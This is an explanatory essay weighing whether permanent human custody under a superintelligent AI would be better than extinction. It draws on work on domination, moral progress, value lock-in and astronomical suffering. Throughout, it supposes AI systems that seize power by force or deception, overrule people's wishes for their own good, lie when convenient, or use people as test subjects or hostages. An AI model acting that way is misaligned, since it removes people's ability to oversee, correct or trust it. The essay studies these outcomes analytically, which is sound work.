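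Nesov expects that an AI would need nothing from people, which would give it little reason to order them about. Bales adds that a sufficiently advanced AI would have little to fear from their anger. It could then dominate people completely while almost never interfering with them. Pettit would say that these people were not free at all, though someone who thinks freedom is the absence of interference would call them very free. People might have consented to stewardship in advance, which could make the AI's power more legitimate, but their descendants could never withdraw that consent.

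### Dignity

Some philosophers think domination mainly damages people's standing, not their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Pettit's description of the standing people should have as "a voice worth hearing and an ear worth addressing." People in custody could still give each other this standing, but whether the AI gave it to them would depend on how it treated them. Being much less intelligent than the AI would not be degrading in itself, just as losing to a grandmaster doesn't make a chess player less worthy of respect.

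Paternalism is harder to reconcile with equal standing. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit says that a paternalist imposes his own interpretation of someone's interests and discounts that person's interpretation as inferior. When a husband does this to his wife, part of the insult is that he has no good reason to think he knows better. A superintelligence often would know better, so that part of the insult would disappear.

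But knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to decide. A surgeon knows far more than her patient about his heart and still needs his consent to operate on it. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the opposite view the "expert/boss fallacy." Suppose a man in the managed society wants to climb a mountain. An AI respects his right to decide if it tells him he has a one in fifty chance of dying and then lets him go, but not if it quietly adjusts his brain so that he loses interest in mountains, even if he lives longer and never minds.

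A custodian could avoid paternalism in most of private life, but if it kept control of the future for people's own good, it would still overrule their judgement on the largest question they face. An indifferent AI would keep control for its own purposes, so it wouldn't insult them in this way, but few people would take much comfort in that.

Whether people could lose their dignity altogether depends on the kind of dignity. For Immanuel Kant, dignity is a worth beyond any price that people have because they are capable of reason and morality, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights calls it "inherent". Nobody can take away this kind of dignity. A slaveholder disrespects it without reducing it, and people in custody would have as much of it as anyone alive today. The Roman word *dignitas* referred more to rank and bearing, which people can certainly lose. Sparrow expects people to pander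 to a superintelligence as dogs and cats try to please their owners. A population that spent its days performing for the cameras would have lost an important kind of dignity, though an AI that ignored flattery would give people no reason to behave like this.

On either understanding of dignity, custody seems less bad than extinction caused by the AI. An AI that kills everyone disrespects their inherent worth far more than one that lets them live without power, and it leaves nobody alive to carry themselves with dignity.

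### From "unfree" to "as bad as dead"

Suppose that Sparrow is right and nobody in custody would be free. It follows that custody is bad in an important respect, but not that it is as bad as extinction. To see the gap, set aside future generations and the lost galaxies, and give an ordinary person's life in the human-directed future a value of 100 and extinction a value of 0. Let *w* be the part of the 100 that depends on freedom and dignity. If custody is just as good in every other way, its retained fraction is

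$$r=\frac{100-w}{100}$$

The earlier comparison of population views gave each person in comfortable custody 90 points, which in effect set *w* at 10. Someone who thinks half the value of life depends on freedom gets an *r* of 0.5. For *r* to reach 0, *w* has to be 100, which means love, health, music and everything else are worth nothing to a person without freedom. For *r* to be negative, domination has to be bad enough to outweigh all of them.

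One way to defend an *r* of about 0 is to give freedom absolute priority, so that no amount of anything custody preserved could make up for the freedom it took away. But extinction would not restore that freedom. It would end people's domination only by leaving them with no choices at all. If the aim is to maximise freedom, custody is at least as good as extinction in that respect, and friendship and good health make it better overall. Extinction is better only if the aim is to minimise domination, whatever else is lost, and that aim would also count in favour of painlessly killing everyone who lives under a dictator.

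In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls set out the best-known priority rule in modern political philosophy. It ranks basic liberties above economic gains, but not above staying alive, and it applies only in societies with reasonably favourable conditions.

The other way to reach 0 is to say that an unfree life has no worth for the person living it. This has the appalling implication that someone who painlessly killed a slave with no hope of freedom took nothing of value from him. People who fought slavery generally believed that slaves' lives were worth a great deal, which was partly why slavery outraged them.

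The philosophers who make the case about freedom make much weaker claims than these. Sparrow calls the arrival of superintelligence disastrous for human freedom, but he allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become its pets. Pettit says that the domination of a choice may always be "pro tanto bad", meaning bad as far as it goes, so other things could outweigh it. Bales says that the harm of domination has to be weighed against any benefits.

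The stronger claim is easier to find in politics. Patrick Henry is supposed to have said "give me liberty, or give me death" in 1775, and New Hampshire's motto is "Live Free or Die". People usually use such slogans in fights they have some chance of winning. Someone who would accept an even chance of death to win freedom values life without it at no more than half of life with it. That is a very heavy weight on freedom, but it supports an *r* of at most 0.5, not 0. Rebels often fight for their children's freedom too, so their choices may overstate how much they value their own.

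Some people have chosen death with no prospect of victory, including enslaved people who killed themselves to avoid recapture. Their choices are strong evidence of how bad their lives were. But enslaved people endured whippings, exhausting labour and the sale of their children as well as domination, so we can't conclude from these choices that domination alone would make a comfortable life worthless.

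Each of these people was also deciding about their own life, whereas extinction would impose the same decision on eight billion others, most of whom might prefer a kind master to death. Anyone who killed them to spare them from domination would interfere at will, and without their consent, in every choice they had left.

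## What is lost if human development stops?

People under custody could be healthy and almost never interfered with, yet learn nothing new, never grow beyond their present abilities and never correct their moral mistakes. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe even if life goes on comfortably. How much is lost through stagnation, beyond the loss of resources and freedom, depends on which kinds of development stop.

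### Forbidden research and redundant research

An AI could end human discovery by forbidding any research that might produce a rival. Such a ban would be hard to keep narrow, because a rival would need fast computers and people might also build one by copying the human brain. A cautious AI might therefore stop both chip design and much of neuroscience. An AI confident that it would notice any dangerous project in time might step in only when a project was nearly finished. People in its custody could then still study whales and look for a malaria vaccine.

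Under custody, the AI might not forbid research but already know the answers, leaving human scientists redundant. Scientists in a free society could become redundant too, along with other workers. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill expects advanced AI to develop new technologies rapidly, within years or decades, and eventually to leave essentially nothing to discover. Redundancy is therefore a weak reason to prefer a human-directed future to custody. A ban on research would be a stronger reason, because it would take away something that free people could have had.

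How much people would lose under AI custody depends partly on whether knowledge is valuable to have or to discover. If its value lies in having it, custody might be wonderful for science, since the AI could explain dark matter to anyone who asked. People would lose only what the AI withheld or what they couldn't understand. The AI would need to share what it knew, though. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, points out that a society does not make progress just because each relevant fact is known by someone. Suppose a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer can design a safer net. Dolphins won't benefit until these three people talk to each other and to the fishermen.

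A discovery can be valuable as an intellectual achievement and as an addition to human knowledge, and custody threatens only the second kind of value. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, working largely alone in India, rediscovered many results that Europeans already had. His reasoning was as brilliant as if he had been first, but those results added nothing to what humanity knew. A student in custody could still rediscover results this way by refusing to look up the answers, but no human could extend the frontier of knowledge. Parfit's second group, who care about what later centuries might achieve, would mind this a great deal. Most other people never extend the frontier anyway, and few of them would delay a cancer cure so that a human could have the satisfaction of finding it.

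### What people could have become

Custody could also limit how far people themselves develop. A small allotment of matter would keep them below the level of the AIs in charge, as Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, but it would still leave them a lot of room to grow. By Bostrom's figures, one star could support 10²⁵ human minds, which is 10¹⁵ brains' worth of computation for each of ten billion people. Even the sunlight that falls on the Earth would be enough for about half a million brains' worth each, if people used all of it for computing. Lack of resources would therefore hardly restrict anyone who wanted to be a hundred times cleverer or to live for a million years. But the AI could forbid either, and it has a reason to, because a person with 10¹⁵ brains' worth of computation might be the sort of rival it wants to prevent.

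It is hard to say how bad such a rule would be. Most people would think that a girl who stayed ten years old forever had missed something important, even if she was happy and loved and never felt the lack of it. Perhaps ordinary adults are in the same position relative to what they could become. But the example may be persuasive only because children normally grow up. Few people think a contented eighty-year-old has had a tragic life because she never gained abilities beyond the normal human range.

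Free people might also forbid enhancement. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay on eutopia, suggest that a broadly liberal society could ban the most valuable goods because they seemed unnatural. Unlike people in custody, though, a free society could lift the ban if it changed its mind.

### How people came to reject slavery

Stopping moral change could do more damage than stopping science, because people often cannot see their own moral mistakes. When John Newton first took command of a slave ship in 1750, he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. According to *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

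Newton's earlier attitude was normal. The historian Christopher Brown told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that before the eighteenth century nobody organised a movement to abolish slavery as such. Enslaved people escaped and rebelled whenever they could, and others objected to particular practices. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, for example, disputed the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the people it had conquered in the Americas. The wider campaign began in Britain, where activists formed an abolition committee in 1787. According to the Sentience Institute, Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

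Brown thinks good arguments were not enough to bring about abolition, which also had to seem useful to important people. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the campaign's timing to the American Revolution and its aftermath. People kept learning after emancipation. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with systems of free labour, and how freed people shaped the idea of freedom by fighting over the terms. She calls such trials "experiments in living" and thinks they are more likely to correct a society's biases when everyone affected can take part.

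*Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) argues that we can judge a change in moral norms by the process that produced it instead of by the result. If people changed their norms by reducing bias or by trying out another way of living, we have some reason to think the new norms are better. This is a reply to sceptics, who might say that "progress" is only a flattering name for change towards whatever people now believe.

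Under AI custody, people could still argue, but protest would lose most of its force, because strikes and boycotts would put no pressure on an AI that needs nothing from people. They would also need the AI's permission for any experiment in living that broke its rules.

### A custodian in 1750

Suppose that an AI had taken charge in 1750, cured smallpox, ended famine and otherwise kept human practices as they were. Slave ships like John Newton's would still be sailing. Most free people would not have objected, because they took slavery for granted. If the AI consulted only slave owners, it would never have heard the very serious objections of the people they enslaved.

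Two facts complicate this seemingly decisive case against freezing anything. One is that people might still have slaves today even if they had kept control in 1750. Brown thinks abolition was very unlikely, and 80,000 Hours treats the fact that a lasting campaign against slavery arose only once in history as a clue that it depended on chance. But if such a movement had even a 1% chance of starting in each century, it would almost certainly start within 100,000 years, and under the freeze it never could.

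A freeze in 1750 would also have prevented the Holocaust, nuclear weapons and factory farms. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that farming now makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year. They think this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being, so the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. If they are right, the freeze might have done more good than harm so far. It still looks like a bad choice for the next billion years, because it would have made slavery impossible to abolish, and people today can still close the factory farms.

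### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

Even with slavery outlawed, freezing human development now could make serious wrongs permanent. Williams argues that every generation is probably party to some moral catastrophe it doesn't recognise, meaning serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people are responsible. His examples have on the order of a million victims a year.

Williams argues partly from history. Nearly every past society did terrible things while thinking well of itself. The Romans considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams allows that some generation may eventually get everything right, but he expects that generation's parents to have got nearly everything right, and ours did not. His own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

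He also argues from the sheer number of ways to go wrong. Perhaps we are mistaken about animals, prisons, abortion, foreign aid or something that nobody has thought of. If someone is 95% sure about each of 15 independent issues, the chance of being right about all of them is

$$0.95^{15}\approx0.46$$

which leaves a 54% chance of at least one catastrophe. The exact figure depends on how the issues are related. If all the possible mistakes stood or fell together, the chance of avoiding them would be 95%, but if no two could be true at once, it would be only 25%. Williams thinks his figures are conservative, because the real list is longer and some items on it are much more likely than 5%. He assumes that there are moral facts to be wrong about. Someone who doubts this can still ask whether people would be horrified by their own conduct if they knew more, as Newton eventually was.

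If the society under AI custody has eight billion people who each live for a century, 80 million are born every year. A million victims a year would then be about one person in 80, though they would total 5 × 10¹⁵ over the five billion years until the Sun dies. If the victims' lives were worth nothing to them, the total value of human lives there would fall by 1.25%. Their treatment would be a monstrous injustice, but it would cancel only a small part of what makes survival better than extinction. Farm animals could change this result completely, since at present rates hundreds would suffer for every person born.

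Discovering a moral mistake would not be enough to end it. Williams remarks that a society cannot restructure itself when its moral views change if it is ruled by a foreign power or a despot, or if its laws are too rigid. In 1861, the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government any power to abolish slavery and ruled out later amendments on the matter, but the states never ratified it. People under AI custody could be stuck with a rule of that kind, and might find it worse to know that it was wrong than never to have noticed. They would be less to blame than the citizens of a democracy, but this would not reduce the harm to the victims.

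### Why a freeze could outlast any regime

No past regime has kept a society's values fixed for long. MacAskill points to the deaths of rulers, their inability to choose what the next generation will believe, and the inventions and foreign rivals that upset their plans. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. Advanced technology could remove each source of change. Rulers could stop aging, there could be nothing left to invent, and a single power could govern the world. Parents or governments could also design children's preferences so that the next generation agrees with them and has no wish to rebel, which would leave the regime with no need for secret police.

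The control doesn't have to be perfect from the beginning. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government secure for 10 years uses that time to become secure for the next 20, then for 40 after that, and so on. At that rate, 29 successful steps would cover five billion years, but each step would have to be very reliable. With a 99% chance of success at each step, the government would have about a 75% chance of lasting the whole time, compared with less than 5% if the chance at each step were 90%.

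MacAskill calls the broader phenomenon persistent path-dependence, in which an event that could easily have gone otherwise shapes the future for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. He is far from certain that this will happen. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power ruling the Earth would meet competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Anyone relying on that competition to bring reform would wait more than 300,000 times as long as pharaohs ruled ancient Egypt.

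Human morality could still change under custody, even though the AI's control is guaranteed to last. On a reserve where people still die and children quarrel with their parents, attitudes could change as much as they ever have. Moral stagnation is a greater risk in the managed society, partly because of its comforts. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and others with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in the same way, a custodian that cured ageing could nearly halt moral progress, even without censorship. A free society that cured ageing would face the same problem.

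### Mill's stationary state

John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, thought the end of economic growth would probably be an improvement, though economists before him had generally dreaded it. He disliked a society in which everyone was trampling and elbowing to get ahead, and argued that "a stationary condition of capital and population implies no stationary state of human improvement." He expected people to have as much room as ever for moral and social progress, and to be more likely to make it once they stopped worrying about getting rich.

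A humanity confined to one planet need not decay. People can enjoy friendship and football without expanding into space, and they still run races although cars are faster. Art probably depends more on a changing world, since novelists and musicians often draw on experiences that earlier generations never had. But people in each new generation would still fall in love and lose their parents, which would give artists a good deal of material.

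However, the citizens of Mill's stationary state govern themselves, unlike people in custody. They limit inheritances by law, restrain population growth and keep inventing machines to shorten the working day. Mill also warned that a country cannot stay independent if it falls far behind its neighbours. People in custody have already fallen behind the AI and lost their independence, so they could make Mill's improvements only where the AI allowed it.

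### An AI that improved human morals

The 1750 example assumes that the custodian would keep slavery. A better custodian might have abolished it immediately, 83 years before Parliament did. For the people in the holds of Newton's ships, this would have been far better than waiting for humanity to end slavery itself. MacAskill and Assadi, in *Beyond Existential Risk*, mention AI that could produce new ethical arguments with superhuman skill. Such an AI might persuade slaveholders as well as overrule them.

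A superintelligence in charge of humanity could also be wrong, and nobody could correct it. Anderson's account of emancipation suggests that even a well-meaning reformer needs to hear from the people affected, who may have a different idea of what freedom involves. The superintelligence could listen to all of them at once, but they could not make it act on what they said. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn of the opposite danger, that a society too anxious about moral error could meddle so much that it stifled the openness it needs to improve.

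A custodian aware of this danger might leave people's institutions alone except to prevent atrocities. Or it could borrow an idea from Williams and give its rules expiry dates, so that each rule lapsed unless people who had lived under it renewed it. Nesov thinks a superintelligence could try to avoid coercion, and could leave some problems unsolved so that people had meaningful challenges. Under an AI like that, human morality might develop faster than it would have in freedom.

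### How much stagnation adds to the loss

The loss from stagnation alone is easiest to see in a case where people govern themselves but can never leave the Solar System, and their development then stops. They would lose little from the end of discovery, since they would run out of major discoveries fairly soon anyway, but they would lose more from the end of moral progress. If they had a 54% chance of taking part in a catastrophe with a million human victims a year, and would otherwise have corrected it quickly, the expected loss would be about 0.7% of the value of their lives. The loss could be many times larger if the victims were animals or if the wrong affected most people. Some of it also counts as a loss of freedom, because people who could change their own laws would be unlikely to leave a recognised atrocity in place for ever.

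People could lose far more under a ban on enhancement. If enhancement would have made a free life ten times as good, the retained fraction for people now alive would fall from the earlier 0.90 to 0.09. It would stay at 0.90 if a person can benefit from little more than a good century of life.

On the linear impersonal view, what happens to the morals of people around one star is trivial compared with what happens in the other galaxies. Moral progress would still matter enormously in a free future, because the people who settled those galaxies could waste most of them by keeping early twenty-first-century values.

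## When would survival be worse than extinction?

People would also lose the galaxies, their freedom and any further progress if they went extinct, so these losses alone can't make custody worse than extinction. The retained fraction can be negative only if custody contains something bad that extinction doesn't, most obviously severe suffering, and enough of it to outweigh whatever is good in the survivors' lives.

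### How bad is bad enough?

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use a deliberately crude scale on which a mostly happy life scores +1, a mostly unhappy one −1, and never existing 0. A generation of three billion happy people and five billion unhappy ones scores −2 billion, which they call a net suffering outcome. But a million good generations could follow a bad one, so a comparison with extinction has to include everyone who will ever live. They call a negative total for all those lives a pan-generational net suffering outcome. They think classical utilitarians might accept a bad period in exchange for greater happiness later, but would never accept a negative total.

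Ordinary hardship probably isn't enough to make survival worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor discuss a study of slum dwellers in Calcutta, who were less satisfied with their lives than richer people but more satisfied than one might expect. One mother who had lost two daughters took joy in her surviving son, who was about to start work at a bakery. Sotala and Gloor point out that people can be satisfied with their lives and still have painful feelings, but the study suggests that even life on a reserve with failed harvests could be better than extinction.

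Still, people judge some conditions to be worse than death. In a 2016 survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most said this about incontinence, depending on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed. They were mostly imagining these conditions, and people often adapt to things they once dreaded. Requests for euthanasia where it is legal are firmer evidence.

Some people reject this kind of adding up. Suffering-focused ethics gives preventing suffering more weight than creating happiness, and in its strictest versions no amount of happiness can make up for suffering as bad as torture. One torture victim among ten billion happy people would then make custody worse than extinction. But the same would be true of a human-directed future with one torture victim, and of the world today, so this is an objection to human survival in general more than to custody.

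Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. Such an outcome need not be worse than extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of a future with 10²⁵ unhappy beings and 10³⁵ happy ones. About one being in ten billion would be unhappy, and a classical utilitarian would much prefer this future to an empty universe. Conversely, a few thousand captives who spent their lives in agony would be better off dead, though their total suffering might be much too small to count as an s-risk. Most writing on s-risks is about minds that an AI might create, not about human survivors.

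### Experiments and labour

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) calls an s-risk "incidental" if an agent causes the suffering as a by-product of pursuing its goals, and "agential" if the agent wants to cause harm. A third category covers natural suffering, such as that of wild animals. Baumann's model for the incidental kind is factory farming, although he thinks it is too small to be an s-risk itself.

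People in custody could suffer in the same way if the AI had a use for them. It would hardly need their labour, since machines would work better. It might want information, though, and Baumann mentions scientifically useful experiments that seriously harm their subjects. For the subjects' lives to be worse than death, the AI would have to want knowledge that it couldn't get more easily from records or painless tests, and it would have to give their pain almost no weight. It would also have to keep finding new questions, because it could stop experimenting once it had its answers. At some point it could probably simulate people instead, though a sufficiently detailed simulation might suffer too.

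A good reply to this worry is Nesov's argument that a technologically mature superintelligence would have no use for people. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he compares the slight goodwill he thinks an AI might have with the attitude people would probably take to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would want the octopuses to die out or suffer if preventing it were safe and took almost no resources. Nesov adds that even this minimal goodwill would last indefinitely if the AIs can keep their values from drifting.

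The reply doesn't cover the period before the AI is mature, when it might still need human workers or test subjects. More importantly, it doesn't account for an AI that wants something *for* people, or wants them to be a certain way, without having any use for them. An AI with no interest in people would have little reason to leave them alive, so their survival would suggest that it had some preference about them. It could be indifferent to their suffering and still care a great deal about, say, their numbers or their customs. If its values never drifted, even a mistaken preference would persist.

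Looking after people would take few resources, but that doesn't settle the matter either. A comment on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make humans extremely unlikely to cause serious trouble by using less than a trillionth of its resources. Because so little is needed, the commenter argues, even a tiny preference for people to live or die would matter more than any side effects of the AI's other projects. The same reasoning applies to how the survivors live. An AI could keep them comfortable or miserable with few resources, so even a slight reason to prefer misery could be enough.

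### Care for the wrong thing

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to edit them, because its other preferences would distort this one. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" has many readings, most of which people wouldn't like. Similarly, dog breeders are fond of pugs but have given them faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

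Distorted care would be worse than extinction only if the AI valued something about people that conflicts with their well-being, and gave their suffering too little weight to stop. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they considered the "improper" dreams it might cause worse than the pain. An AI that had learned its values there might still be withholding pain relief a million years later. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that an AI faithfully aligned with today's values could likewise lock in today's blind spots.

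An AI with nearly the right values could therefore be more dangerous than one with completely alien values. A paperclip maximiser has no particular reason to keep anyone in pain, whereas an AI that almost shares human values would try to create a world with people in it. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering calls these cases "near misses" and warns that some could cause astronomical suffering. In the most extreme case, a sign error, a small fault could make an AI with a complete description of human values minimise what it was supposed to maximise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whom Sotala and Gloor cite, has proposed never giving an AI such a description, so that no simple error could make it pursue outcomes worse than death.

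Most near misses would presumably be much milder. An AI that overvalued folk music might make people attend many concerts, but their lives would still be worth living. Nobody knows what share of the possible mistakes would be disastrous.

An AI might mistakenly treat every death as a failure and keep people alive who wanted to die, removing their last means of escape. Its medicine would be good enough to do this for a very long time. The AI would only have to value continued life for its own sake and give little weight to what the person felt or wanted. Some people already take roughly this attitude to dying relatives, but today's medicine limits how long they can act on it.

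### Hostages and cruelty

People could also suffer in a conflict between AIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an uncompassionate faction can extort a compassionate one by threatening to cause something terrible. This requires at least two AIs, neither of which can easily defeat the other. One must care about people, and the other must be able and willing to hurt them. The custodian's care would then put people in danger, because threatening them would be useless if no AI would make concessions to protect them.

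Sotala and Gloor find a similar problem with one proposed safety measure, which would give an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal failed certain checks. If the fallback were to reduce suffering, rival AIs could create suffering to coerce it. A threat harms nobody if the other side gives in, and an AI known for never giving in might receive few threats. The danger is greatest when one side misjudges the other, or carries out a threat so that its next one will be believed. A single AI in secure control would have no rivals on Earth.

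Deliberate cruelty requires an AI that wants people to suffer. Baumann lists sadism, hatred and retribution as possible motives for agential s-risks. An AI would have no obvious reason to develop sadism by itself, though a malevolent developer could build it in. Retribution seems more likely, because many otherwise decent people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Human judges who believe this are limited by, among other things, how long a criminal lives. An AI that took the principle literally could keep criminals alive and punish them indefinitely. Sotala and Gloor raise the same possibility for future human societies.

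### Who would want such a world?

Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into undesired, enforced and desired ones, depending on whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. The wiki of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives an example of each. Its undesired dystopia is a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everybody hates the system, but nobody dares to be the first to stop. The standard enforced dystopia is George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The desired example comes from Bostrom, who imagines a civilisation that hands over more and more of its activity to digital minds until nobody in it is conscious, though it appears to thrive.

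If we count the AI among those living in the world, painful experiments, forced survival and cruelty would be enforced dystopias, because the AI wants them and people don't. A hostage crisis could be an undesired dystopia if both AIs wanted to end it but neither could safely back down. Distorted care could lead to a desired dystopia if the AI edited people until they approved of how they lived.

A dystopia in Ord's sense need not be worse than extinction, since it only has to have little or no value. The wiki notes that for a classical utilitarian, even a world where everyone permanently lives as well as today's most privileged people might qualify. Bostrom's unconscious society contains no welfare at all, so on most views it would be about as bad as extinction. Alexander's society is more plausibly worse than extinction. But if the AI edits people until they really are happy, it is hard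 to argue that suffering makes their world worse than extinction. If the edits changed only what people said, they might still be suffering.

### A 1% chance of something terrible

Suppose that custody has a 99% chance of being worth +10, with extinction at 0, and a 1% chance of being worth −*x*. Survival is then better than extinction in expectation only if

$$0.99\times10-0.01x>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad x<990$$

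The bad version of custody can be up to 99 times as bad as the good version is good before survival becomes worse than extinction. This threshold assumes that a unit of suffering matters as much as a unit of happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the term "normative exchange rate" for how much happiness a person thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. If it takes *k* units of happiness to offset one of suffering, the threshold is divided by *k*. The table gives the largest *x* at which survival still breaks even, for different exchange rates and chances of the bad version.

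| Chance of the bad version | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 990 | 99 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 999 | 99.9 |

With an exchange rate of 100 and a 1% risk of the bad version, survival is worse than extinction in expectation even if the bad version contains only as much suffering as the good version contains happiness. As the exchange rate *k* grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero, which corresponds to the strict view that nothing can make up for the worst suffering.

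The Center compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. It says the tickets are worth having only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than one's exchange rate. Someone who expected a ratio of 50 to one would want the tickets at an exchange rate of 10 but not at 100. Some prominent effective altruists told the Center they expected a ratio of a million to one for the future as a whole. The Center considers this much too high, given how little anyone knows, but agrees that the ratio is probably above one.

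Nobody can say whether 1% is a reasonable figure for custody. The Center points out that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If each of the five routes described above had an independent chance of one in 500, the chance of at least one would be about 1%. But each route requires several things to be true of the AI at once, so one in 500 may be far too high for some of them.

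How long custody lasts can matter more than how likely it is to be bad. Suppose that under good custody, each person alive at the takeover gets another 100 happy years, while under bad custody, the AI keeps each of them alive for a million miserable ones. If a miserable year is as bad as a happy year is good, survival is worse than extinction for them in expectation whenever the chance of bad custody is above one in 10,001. The threshold is this low because bad custody lasts 10,000 times as long. If the happy lives also lasted a million years, the chance of bad custody would have to exceed 50%.

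Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, argues that it is especially hard to justify exposing people to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for somebody else's "pure benefit", meaning a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, driving a little recklessly may be right to get an injured person to hospital, but not to intensify someone's pleasure. Knutsson adds that the victims in a terrible future would generally be different people from those who would have flourished in a good one, so the victims would gain nothing from the good future.

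For people alive at the takeover, this objection is fairly weak, because survival spares them from death and they both face the risk and stand to gain. It is stronger for later generations, who can't consent and would lose nothing by never existing. Someone could therefore accept custody for themselves but refuse to have children under it. However, parents today expose every child to a small risk of a terrible life, and most people don't think this makes having children wrong. Knutsson's principle makes the gamble harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

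### A right to die

A right to die would greatly change these calculations. If the people facing a million miserable years could end their lives after one, survival would be better for them in expectation unless the chance of the bad version were above about 99%. Custody could hardly be much worse than extinction for someone who could die painlessly at any time and judged their own situation well, because they could in effect choose the outcome extinction would have given them, and they would also have a chance at a life worth living.

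A right to die might not protect everyone whose life under AI custody contained more bad than good. A depressed person may want to die and be glad years later that they didn't, so a caring AI would probably offer treatment and insist on a waiting period. Others would stay alive through terrible suffering because of their religion, because they feared death, or because they falsely hoped for rescue. A father might stay alive because his daughter needed him, and he might be right to, even if his own life contained much more bad than good. An AI could also make the right useless by editing people so that they never wanted to die.

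Young children couldn't use the right. If every generation in the study population suffered badly until it was old enough to choose, and enough people then stayed and had children, total welfare could remain negative forever, even though every adult was free to leave. The right also wouldn't help someone who objects to humanity continuing in a degraded state, since one person's death wouldn't change the species' condition.

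The right to die, like every other right in custody, would also last only as long as the AI respected it. An AI would have a strong reason to refuse it if it kept people as test subjects or hostages, wanted to punish them, or treated every death as a failure. If an AI granted the right and let people use it, that would be some evidence that it had none of these motives.

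## How much depends on whether the AI cares about people?

An AI that cared about people would not want to use them as test subjects, and it might honour a right to die. Under AI stewardship, the AI is devoted to people's good, but they are still powerless. Comparing stewardship with custody by a misaligned AI therefore helps to separate the harm caused by the AI's motives from the harm of being powerless.

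| | Custody by a misaligned AI | AI stewardship |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI gained authority | Usually by force or deception | People might choose it, or it might seize power to prevent a disaster |
| What the AI aims at | Something other than people's good | The good of the people in its care |
| People's share of resources | Whatever the AI is willing to spare | Possibly as much as they can use |
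| Can people revise or end it? | No | No, though the AI may take their wishes into account |
| Does the AI tell the truth? | When it is useful | Probably, unless it thinks a lie would be kinder |

Only the AI's aim and people's inability to end the arrangement follow from the definitions. The other entries are tendencies. A misaligned AI could fool people into voting it into power, and a devoted AI could take over by force to stop a nuclear war. It may also be unclear whether people chose to give up control. Growiec (2026), in *On visions of a good future for humanity in a world*, imagines a loss of control that is partial and voluntary at first, then suddenly becomes permanent and coercive.

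### What people would want if they knew more

A caring AI has to decide whether to give people what they ask for or what it thinks is good for them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) looks for an option between these two. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what Fred would ask for if he knew the facts, which in this case is box B.

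Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should act on what humankind as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act only where these wishes agree. It would weigh how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might cancel a weak and confused one among 60%. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific future.

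The AI would first work out what people wanted to replace it with, such as a constitution, a legislature or another AI. If people's improved wishes were to have no such system at all, it would shut down. As people grew wiser, their actual decisions would count for more, until they could govern by direct vote. Yudkowsky therefore thinks humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god".

That conclusion seems hasty, because until direct voting began, the AI would act on its own prediction of what wiser people would want. Suppose everyone on Earth asked it to stop, and it predicted that they would bitterly regret this later. Their request would count for something, but the predicted regret could outweigh it. Yudkowsky accepts that among friends, Fred's continued disagreement should settle the matter, because humans are bad at this kind of prediction and too fond of meddling. He thinks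 different precautions apply to an AI.

As a precaution, he considers a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI starts and approves or vetoes it. But a judge from 1800 who saw the United States of 2000 might have rejected it because of interracial marriage, so a human veto could block moral progress as well as disasters. Building such an AI is also a problem, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents the idea as something to try only if one is extremely confident of being able to align an AI with complicated goals.

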